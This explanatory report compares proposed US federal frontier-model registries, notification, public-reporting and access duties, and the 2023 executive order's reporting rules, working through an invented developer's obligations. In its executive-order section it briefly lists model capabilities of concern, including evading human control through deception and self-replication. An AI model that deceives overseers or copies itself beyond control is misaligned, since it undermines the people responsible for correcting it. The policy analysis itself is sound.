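# What developers would have had to disclose under proposed US federal frontier model registries

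## The proposals, and four kinds of disclosure duty

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and few companies can afford to train one. Since 2023, members of Congress from both parties have drafted proposals that would require those companies to identify themselves to a federal agency, warn it of a coming release, publish an account of a model's dangers, or give government testers the model itself. None of the proposals had become law by early September 2026. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed some of the same duties by making developers report to the Commerce Department on their largest training runs.

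"Registry" can loosely refer to any of these arrangements, but strictly, it means an official list on which a company or model must appear. Only two of the bills would create one. The others impose different kinds of duty, so what a developer would have had to disclose depends first on which kind applied.

### Registration, notification, public reporting and access

Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list, often as a condition of operating or releasing. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has paid a fee and filed a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the statements and publish a list of the companies that had filed. This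 is not a licence, because the registration clause does not let the Under Secretary refuse a complete form or provide for a safety review of the company's models at filing.

Notification means telling an agency that something is planned or has happened, without creating a list or implying permission. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would require anyone seeking to deploy a covered model (one that meets the bill's test for being subject to its duties) to "provide written notification to the Under Secretary" and submit the findings of a prescribed evaluation. Here and in most of the drafts, deployment means making the model available outside the company that built it.

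Public reporting duties require developers to make information available to anyone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would require the developer of a new frontier model to publish a report on it "on a publicly available website" before or when deploying it. No official would have to receive or approve the report. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), which its sponsors unveiled on 26 March 2026, would also require the makers of the largest models to publish certain information about how they train them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

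Access gives the government the model itself, rather than a description of it. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company about to release a frontier model to give a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) "access to the frontier artificial intelligence model". That includes the weights (the numbers learned in training), and whoever holds them can run the model.

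The four duties differ greatly in practice. A list of registered companies gives an agency little more than contact details. A notification depends on the developer correctly judging that the triggering event has occurred. A public report lets outsiders compare companies and hold them to what they said, but the company writes it and decides what to measure under the statute's headings. Only access to the model frees officials from relying on the developer's own account. Access is also the most expensive of the four, because the government needs people who can test the model and a secure place to keep it, since foreign intelligence services would like to steal it.

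Most of the drafts combine several duties, and the boundaries between them are not always sharp. For example, a developer might release a model to a few customers who are bound to secrecy for security reasons. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer postpone the public report on that model if it sent the report to the Under Secretary in the meantime, so the report would function as a notification until the secrecy ended.

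### The 2023 framework

The earliest proposal, the one-page "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", came from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. They were then the chair and ranking member of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Akin Gump's law-firm notice of the plan, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), is dated 7 September 2023. The framework called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, but did not name the body or place it within the government. Companies would have had to register with that body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

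The senators' only statement about what companies would register is that licensing requirements "should include the registration of information about AI models". They did not specify any of that information, such as training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), test results, weights, security measures or ownership. They also set no deadline for filing and no rule for keeping an entry up to date. To hold a licence, a developer would also have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting, but the senators left open whether it would have to file its test results. Their oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences, which might have given it some of this information in practice.

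The framework is more definite about disclosure to people outside the government:

- Developers would have to give users, and companies that deploy their systems, "essential information about the training data, limitations, accuracy, and safety" of their models, in simple and comprehensible form.
- Independent researchers would get access to the data that they need to evaluate a model's performance.
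- Users would have a right to an affirmative notice that they are interacting with an AI model or system.
- Companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations would have to give notice when it is making decisions, adverse ones in particular.
- Providers would have to watermark AI-generated deepfakes or make some other technical disclosure about them.

The oversight body would set up a public database of information about models and systems, including significant adverse incidents and failures that cause harm. Blumenthal and Hawley did not explain how this database related to the information that companies would register. The page could be describing a single public register or two collections with different contents. As a statement of principles, it did not need to specify which, but the framework therefore expresses an intention to have a model registry and does not establish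 one.

### From the 2024 letter to the 2025 bill

The next proposal was narrower, covering only extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), a press release of 16 April 2024, announced a letter from King, a Maine independent, and Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and Jerry Moran to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The four senators wanted federal oversight of frontier hardware, development and deployment. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) recounted the reporting duties in the 2023 executive order and urged Congress to consider a permanent framework. A president can revoke an executive order, as happened to this one nine months later. The senators had not chosen an oversight agency, and AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme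 Risks* (2024), an archive entry on the letter, refers to potential oversight entities in the plural. They presented the letter as an attempt to start a dialogue.

Eight months later they had a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S.5616), which Romney introduced on 19 December 2024 with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire as co-sponsors. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The main duty on developers would have been notification. They would have had to test the model with an evaluation designed by the office, then send in a written notice and the findings. The sponsors call the evaluation a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan). Owners of the largest data centres would have had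 to report where their facilities are and who owns them. The bill has no registry, though the office might well have compiled lists from this information.

After receiving a notice under S.5616, the Under Secretary could open a review lasting up to 90 days and prohibit the model's deployment if its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks were insufficiently mitigated. The sponsors compared the process to CFIUS, the interagency committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, and promised a presumption of approval. The bill doesn't use that phrase. Its nearest equivalent is that it forbids deploying a model the Under Secretary has prohibited but has no clause expressly making a developer wait during a review. The Secretary of Commerce could issue regulations on timing, which might have added a waiting period.

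The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It lapsed two weeks later, when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) (S.2938). Instead of the independent licensing body they proposed in 2023, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for seven years. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the materials needed to carry out the programme, possibly including code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying. This is an access duty with almost no filing requirement. The bill sets no form or deadline for developers to identify themselves, so the department would first have to find out who had trained a system large enough to be covered.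 Licensing could still come later, since the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of enactment.

The bill went to the same Senate committee as S.5616. Legisletter's tracker page, *S. 2938*, still showed that referral as the latest action in June 2026.

### The three proposals of summer 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and had four co-sponsors, Scott Franklin, Suhas Subramanyam, Erin Houchin and Scott Peters, and described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The draft's main duty is public reporting, and the agency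 it names is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Large developers would publish a frontier AI framework (their written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk), and every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new model. Developers would also notify the Center of safety incidents in confidence, and large developers would undergo regular audits by private organisations licensed by the Center.

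The June draft had no developer registry, though its frontier provisions closely followed recent state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the draft with those laws, identifies the state disclosure programmes as the most notable element the draft left out. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature, both require large frontier developers to keep a current filing on ownership and business information with a state agency. The Center could have identified the large developers from audit reports, but the draft licensed only auditors.

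Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the first of the two actual registries in his Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061), dated 21 July 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would keep a registry of frontier models, and the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would get access to each model at least 21 days before release. The registration and access duties fall on the same company at about the same time, but they are legally separate. The bill's fine of at least $100,000 a day is for violating the access duty, and there is no fine specifically for failing to register. The copy of the bill on Warner's website leaves the bill number and Senate committee blank, so it shows the bill's status only as introduced.

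Two days later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their June draft as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (H.R. 9925), with the same four co-sponsors. In the announcement from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Peters said he had backed the earlier draft so that the group could develop a better bill, and he credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with the improvement. The registration clause was added in the seven weeks after the June draft, and it covers much the same ground as the state filings that the draft had omitted. The bill gives the Center's role to the new Under Secretary at the Commerce Department and keeps the public reports, incident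 notices and private audits in revised form.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce and its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. That was still the latest action on 9 September 2026. Like S.5061 and S.2938, the bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

The following table sorts the duties in the 2023 framework and in the five texts that have statutory language. Several duties have a different recipient from those in neighbouring cells, and the entries include this difference where it matters.

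| Proposal | Registration | Notification | Public reporting | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Companies, with unspecified "information about AI models" | Incident reporting programmes, recipient unspecified | Public database; disclosures to users and deployers | Audits of licence applicants; data for researchers |
| S.5616 (2024) | None | Before deployment, with test findings; data-centre reports | None | Further materials on request during a review |
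| S.2938 (2025) | None | None | None | Code, data and weights on request |
| June 2026 draft | None | Safety incidents; risks from internal use | Framework and transparency report | For licensed private auditors |
| S.5061 (2026) | Models | Voluntary incident reports | None required of developers | Model and weights, 21 days before release |
| H.R. 9925 (2026) | Large developers | Safety incidents; risks from internal use | Framework, transparency report and audit summary | For private auditors and licensed verifiers |

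### A list of models and a list of developers

The two bills with a registry would list different things. Warner's registry would list models. Each provider would have to register a frontier model before introducing it into commerce, so a company with three on the market would have three entries. A company would not have to register a very capable model that it trained and kept for its own use. NIST would have to write rules for contesting the need to register and for removing models from the list.

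Under the FRONTIER Act, each registry entry is a company. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office accurately calls it a "public registry of filed developers". A large developer renews its statement every year, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or a frontier model changes owner. It could release several models between renewals without updating its statement. The duty to file covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying one, so a company that never released anything could still have to file.

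The two bills also differ in how much of the filing Congress would specify. The FRONTIER Act lists the contents of the disclosure statement, which concern the company and its owners. Warner left the contents of a model's entry to NIST, except for an attestation that the provider has submitted the model to an NSA test-bed, a secure environment for trying out models before release. In this respect his registry is close to the phrase that Blumenthal and Hawley used three years earlier. An official could not learn from the statutory contents of either registry alone how large a training run had been or how a model had performed on a dangerous-capability test. Where the proposals require such facts, they mostly do so through notification, public reporting or access.

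### An invented developer

Applying the proposals to the same invented company, Example AI, makes them easier to compare. Its figures are also invented. Example AI is privately held, and over the past 36 months it has earned $8 billion in revenue and spent $15 billion on AI development. It is training a model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters (the learned numbers used to process any one piece of text) on 5 × 10¹³ tokens (words or fragments of words). The training run uses 150,000 chips at a single site, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Example AI plans to release the model on 1 March 2027.

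These figures put the company in the highest of the FRONTIER Act's three size tiers, the "very large" developers, provided that its model also passes the bill's training-compute test. That tier begins above $5 billion in revenue and at $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and companies in it owe every duty that smaller ones owe. The June draft would have used revenue in the previous calendar year, with a threshold of $500 million for large developers. Example AI would easily pass that threshold if its $8 billion came in at a roughly even rate.

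The release date falls after the end of the 119th Congress, and the FRONTIER Act's registration duty would begin no earlier than a year after enactment, so no bill from summer 2026 could have put Example AI on the developers' list by 1 March 2027. The example still treats each proposal as if it were fully in force.

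## The 2023 executive order's reporting list

Unlike the bills, the executive order took effect. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the companies building the most capable models. These companies only had to notify the government.

The order required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological,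 radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Developers could not avoid reporting by adding safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Before training a model, nobody can be sure what it will be able to do, so this definition is hard to apply to a model that is still being planned. The word "potential" deals with part of the problem, and the order deals with the rest by adding thresholds of computing power, which a company can calculate in advance.

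### What companies had to report

Under clause (i)(A), a company had to report any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model. It also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity protections that would "assure the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". The worry is tampering, such as an intruder slipping corrupted data into the training set to give the model a hidden flaw. The clause does not require details such as the size of the run, its start date or the sources of the data, so the Commerce Department would have had to request them.

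Clause (i)(B) covers "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the measures that protect them. The owner and the possessor can be different parties, because a developer may own weights that sit on a cloud company's servers or may license a copy to a business partner. The protective measures mainly serve to prevent theft.

Clause (i)(C) asks for a model's results in red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a model produce harmful output or behaviour. The company also had to describe what it had done to meet its safety objectives, such as mitigations that improved those results. NIST was to write guidance for the tests, but it had 270 days to do so, while the reports were to start within 90. To cover the interval, the order named four subjects on which a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had conducted:

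- lowering the barrier to entry for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could replicate or propagate itself.

The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deception, all of which appear in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The item on influencing events is vague. It most naturally covers a model that acts through other software, for instance by operating a website or a piece of equipment, but a cautious company might have read it more widely.

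The order also did not require a company to run any of these tests. Section 4.2 contains only a duty to report, although the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes it as imposing testing requirements too. At least until NIST's guidance arrived, a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no such results to report.

Clause (ii) required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. The requirement therefore extended beyond AI developers and could have covered a cloud provider that had never trained a model. The clause did not require disclosure of who used the cluster or for what purpose, though a separate part of the order dealt with foreign customers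 of American cloud providers.

### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, and to update that definition regularly. Until then, the order's own thresholds applied. A model had to be reported if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned primarily from biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

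A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the main model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so it would actually take weeks. Anyone with a reportable cluster could still train a reportable model fairly quickly, which explains why the government wanted to know about the hardware as well.

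The interim threshold applies to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. This fits poorly with clause (i)(A), which covers plans. Read literally, the threshold would have left a company preparing its first model of that size with nothing to report until it had finished training it.

### The survey of January 2024

The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 29 January listed the work that agencies had finished under the order, including the use of the Defense Production Act "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information" (quoted by Norman-Diamond, 2024,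 for Fox News). In *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), the law firm Mayer Brown infers that the White House meant the survey.

At least some companies answered. In a later Federal Register notice (2024), the bureau wrote that it had "collected information responsive to the requirements" through the survey, and it gave separate instructions to "companies that completed the survey". It does not appear to have published the questionnaire, the number or names of the recipients, or any of the answers, which the law generally keeps confidential. Whether every recipient replied is also unknown. In its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the exercise a "pilot survey", so it may also have been testing its questions.

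### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule that would have required developers to report quarterly.

The rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and entities organised under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres were not exempt. A foreign company that trained its models abroad would generally have fallen outside the rule, even if it sold them to Americans.

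A covered person would have had to email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. The notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. In the bureau's example, a notice due on 15 April would have had to include everything planned until 15 October. The proposal avoided the difficulty with the order's phrase "was trained" because a plan was enough to trigger the duty.

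The email only had to identify the activity. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification, with a possible extension. A company that had reported once would have to keep confirming that it had nothing new to report until it had done so for seven quarters in a row, or almost two years. The rule would have become part of the bureau's existing survey regulations. Mayer Brown points out that failure to comply with those regulations could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

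The bureau's questions would have had to cover the order's topics of training activities, weights and red-team results. They would also have had to cover a new topic, other information on the safety and reliability of these models or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The bureau's notice lists this topic among the items that section 4.2(a)(i) mandates, but the order has no such clause. The rule adds that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so a developer could have learned from it when to answer but not everything the questions would cover.

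The changes to the thresholds were more modest. The bureau kept the figure for general models and asked for comments on the following parameters:

| Test | Order's interim threshold | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, general model | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Training run, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's maximum speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
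| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No such condition |

"Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in a calculation. Mayer Brown describes the cluster threshold as higher than the order's, which is true of the network speed. But the bureau also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so a company could have had to report a cluster spread over several buildings if the links between them were fast enough.

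The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and noted that the order's threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The range is wide, given that the bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. The bureau may have kept the figure vague to protect its respondents, or the survey may not have established which companies exceeded the thresholds. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

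### What Example AI would have reported

Example AI's training run would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That exceeds the threshold in both the order and the proposed rule. Example AI's 150,000 chips can together perform at most 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so the cluster would also count if its network was fast enough. If Example AI rented the chips, the cloud provider that possessed them would have had to report the cluster.

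If Example AI had settled its plans by early 2026 and started training on 1 September 2026, the proposed rule, if in force, would have required it to mention the run in its notice of 15 April 2026, ten and a half months before the planned release. Within 30 days of receiving the bureau's questions, it would have had to describe the planned training and its protection against tampering. It could have said who would own and hold the weights and how it would guard them, but it would have had no test results yet. If it finished red-teaming in December, it would probably have reported the results in its answers to the questions that followed its notice of 15 January 2027. Those answers could have arrived in mid-February, about two weeks before release.

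The order's list did not include the release date, Example AI's revenue or the names of its shareholders. "Ownership" in clause (i)(B) refers to ownership of the weights. The bureau could have asked about some of the omitted items under its open-ended heading.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law on reporting by AI developers, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

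Opposition began before the first survey went out. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), a news summary from 26 January, describes a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against the use of emergency powers to obtain this information. In March, according to The Washington Times (2024), members of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability disagreed over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

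The critics argued that the Act exists for emergencies and for producing what the military needs. The Act's long title gives them some support, since the U.S. Congress described the aim there as facilitating "the production of goods and services necessary for the national security", although it added "and for other purposes". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked the bureau to withdraw the proposed rule, arguing that AI was not an emergency, that the reports would put proprietary information at risk, and that the government was claiming the right to "ongoing and indefinite" reporting.

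Past practice supports the complaint about indefinite reporting. Bullock (2024), writing for the Institute for Law & AI in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, defends the rule's legality but accepts that the government had mainly used section 705 for one-off assessments of particular industries. The bureau carried out one on artificial intelligence in 1994. The proposed rule, by contrast, had no end date, and the bureau could have changed its questions over time. Unease about the section also predated the AI rule. Bullock recalls that President George H. W. Bush, after signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, objected to using it in peacetime to collect industrial data from American companies.

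The bureau replied that national defence, as the Act defines it, is much wider than arms production and includes homeland security and directly related activities. It then tied each part of the reporting list to national defence. It said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software would need dual-use foundation models, so the government had to know how many companies could build them and whether to stimulate more development. The government also needed the results of reliability tests, because an unpredictable model could injure people in military use, and details of security, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. The results of tests for dangerous capabilities would help the government prepare the defence industry for hostile uses of AI. The bureau argued that officials needed continuous assessments to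 keep their information current.

Some of these links are weaker than others. Training plans and clusters are evidence of industrial capacity in the ordinary sense, but a test of whether a model can replicate itself is not, so the bureau had to argue that the result might lead the government to invest in countermeasures. Section 705 lets the president decide what information is necessary or appropriate, which makes even a loose connection hard to challenge. Bullock adds that nothing in the Act prevents a survey from being continuous, and that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes other than defence production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. In his view, critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy, but had a much weaker case that it was unlawful.

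President Biden's order relied on the information-gathering authority in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Lawfare distinguishes this authority from the power of compulsion in Title I in its discussion of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's later threat to invoke the Act against the AI developer Anthropic. Biden's use of Title VII makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI, but it does not establish that every demand on an AI company is lawful.

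Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting in principle, but both asked for changes. Bullock reports that Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly, with more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, likewise accepted the bureau's role under the Act but raised concerns about the quarterly schedule. By contrast, Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for broader reports, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the rule could sue over it, and he saw no sign that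 one would.

### The revocation

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Bullock expected the bureau to adopt some amended version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Americans for Prosperity welcomed the revocation in its *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), submitted that March, and repeated the charge that Biden had abused emergency powers. In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, Trump instead asked developers to take part in reviews voluntarily.

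The revocation removed the instruction on which the proposed rule depended. The bureau had not finalized the rule by then, and it does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. The quarterly reporting duty therefore never took effect, and the January 2024 survey remains the only known collection of information under section 4.2(a).

President Trump's order did not change section 705 itself. In a 2025 Federal Register notice on its general programme of industry surveys, the bureau still describes responses as mandatory and cites that section as its authority, but gives their frequency as "on occasion". It could in principle have sent AI developers another one-off questionnaire without a new law while the Act remained in force. The extension that Lawfare describes as the most recent ran only through September 2026, so any later survey would require Congress to have renewed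 the Act again.

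## Training compute, training plans and computing clusters

The executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models companies had to report. Two of the later bills, the Senate's S.5616 and the House's FRONTIER Act, kept it, counting a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Although compute determines who has to file under these bills, neither lists the amount used among the things developers would have to report.

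### What a filing would reveal about compute

Under S.5616, a developer would file a written notification before release, along with the findings of the federal evaluation and a report on how it had carried out the government's standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. The evaluation could assess certain features of the model, including the types of data used to train it, but the bill does not mention the amount of compute there either. The Under Secretary could still obtain that figure during a review by requesting any additional materials considered necessary.

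The FRONTIER Act has two main filings, and neither has a heading for compute. The transparency report includes the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. The disclosure statement is about the company. Private auditors could probably see the compute records, since they would have access to all information reasonably necessary for their work, but the bill does not require them to include the amount of compute in their reports.

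A filing would therefore show that a model exceeded the compute threshold, but not by how much. Filings would not distinguish the compute used for Example AI's model, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, from that used for a rival's model trained with 5 × 10²⁷, over 30 times as many. Officials could not use the filings to track how quickly the largest training runs were growing. They would also have no routine way to check borderline cases, because a company that estimated its total at 9 × 10²⁵ would file nothing, and neither bill would require it to submit the calculation.

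### How a developer would calculate the figure

The estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Example AI's model is based on six operations per active parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

The estimate leaves out some computation, such as the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. It also covers only the main training run. Developers now do substantial further training afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

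The House bill counts this later work, since its total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. If Example AI had used half as much data, its main run would have taken 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Using another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would have raised the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, just enough for the bill to cover the model. S.5616 refers only to the "total quantity of compute power" used to train a model. That probably includes the later stages too, but the bill does not list them.

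Both definitions leave unclear whether to count work that contributes to a model without being part of its training. Neither mentions failed runs, small preliminary experiments, or compute used to generate training text with another model. The last omission could matter a great deal, because a developer can pass on some of a large model's abilities by training a much smaller model on its output. On a plain reading, the small model's total would not include the compute used to train the large one.

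### Notice before a training run

Four of the five senators behind S.5616 had originally proposed that developers give notice much earlier. Under their April 2024 framework, according to the text in AGORA's archive, developers would notify the oversight body "when developing a frontier model and prior to initiating training runs". The senators did not specify what the notice would contain. They placed it beside a requirement to follow cybersecurity standards to prevent premature leaks and theft of models. Early notice fits that purpose because a thief can take a model's weights months before release, and an agency that first hears of the model shortly before release can't do much about its security during training.

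The December bill, S.5616, does not require notice before training. Section 8(d) instead requires notice from a person "seeking to deploy" a model. The senators had invited comments on the framework until 17 May 2024 (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*), but the bill's findings do not explain why they dropped the earlier notice. Under the framework, Example AI would have had to give notice before it began training on 1 September 2026. Under the bill, it could have waited until shortly before its release on 1 March 2027, unless the Secretary of Commerce had set an earlier deadline by regulation.

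S.5616 would have given the government one possible way to learn of a training run in progress. The red-teaming standards would have applied while a model was being developed and trained, including during data preparation, and developers would have had to report on how they had followed them. The office's procedures would have determined whether those reports arrived during training or long afterwards.

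The bill's definition is also a problem because it covers only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States", and a model still in training is not accessible to anyone outside the company. Read strictly, the definition would exclude even a finished model awaiting release, which would make the notice before deployment pointless. The office would presumably have read it to include models that a company intended to offer to Americans, but it would have been harder to include a model that the company meant to keep to itself.

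Under the FRONTIER Act, starting a training run can change a company's legal status, but the company does not have to give notice of the run. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. If Example AI had never trained one before, it would become a frontier developer on 1 September and, because of its size, would have 90 days to register. Its name could then appear on the public list by 30 November, three months before release, and an observer might guess that a large run was under way. Later runs would not give observers this clue, because a company already on the list could start another frontier run without any change to its entry.

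The Senate's S.5061 does not require notice before training either, because its duties depend on introducing a model into commerce. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 was the most specific of the federal proposals that would have required advance warning of training. It called for quarterly notices of activities planned for the next six months. Early notice has drawbacks, because companies often change their plans and a schedule of future training runs would be valuable to a competitor. The agency would also learn little about danger from it, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Early notice would mainly give officials time to arrange security and find people to do the testing.

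### Reports on computing clusters

Training runs of this size need buildings full of specialised chips, which are harder to conceal than training plans. The 2024 framework would have required companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI computing hardware to report large acquisitions or usage to the oversight body. These reports could have linked an AI developer to the hardware it was using. The framework also mentioned checks on customers.

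S.5616 would have required much less disclosure. Under section 8(a), the owner of a covered data centre would have reported only "the location of the facility" and "the name of the owner". The executive order had also required a cluster's total computing power, but neither the order nor the bill required the owner to disclose who used the machines or for what. If Example AI rented its chips, the cloud provider would have filed the report, which would not have had to name Example AI.

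The threshold is a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Example AI's chips each perform 10¹⁵, so 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. Its 150,000 chips, all at one site, can perform 1.5 × 10²⁰. But the bill covers only "physically co-located" machines. If Example AI split its chips evenly between two distant sites, each would reach 7.5 × 10¹⁹ and neither would be reportable, even if a fast link allowed the two to train one model together. The bill does not specify whether neighbouring buildings on one campus count as a single site.

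The definition is also unclear about chip speed and networking. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a site could be above or below the threshold depending on which speed its owner used. The definition refers to a maximum, which suggests the faster speed, but the bill does not specify which to use. The executive order made a fast network a condition for reporting a cluster. In S.5616, the reference to networks follows the word "including", so it looks more like an example than a condition. A large site with slower connections might then have to report, although it would be less suited to training a frontier model.

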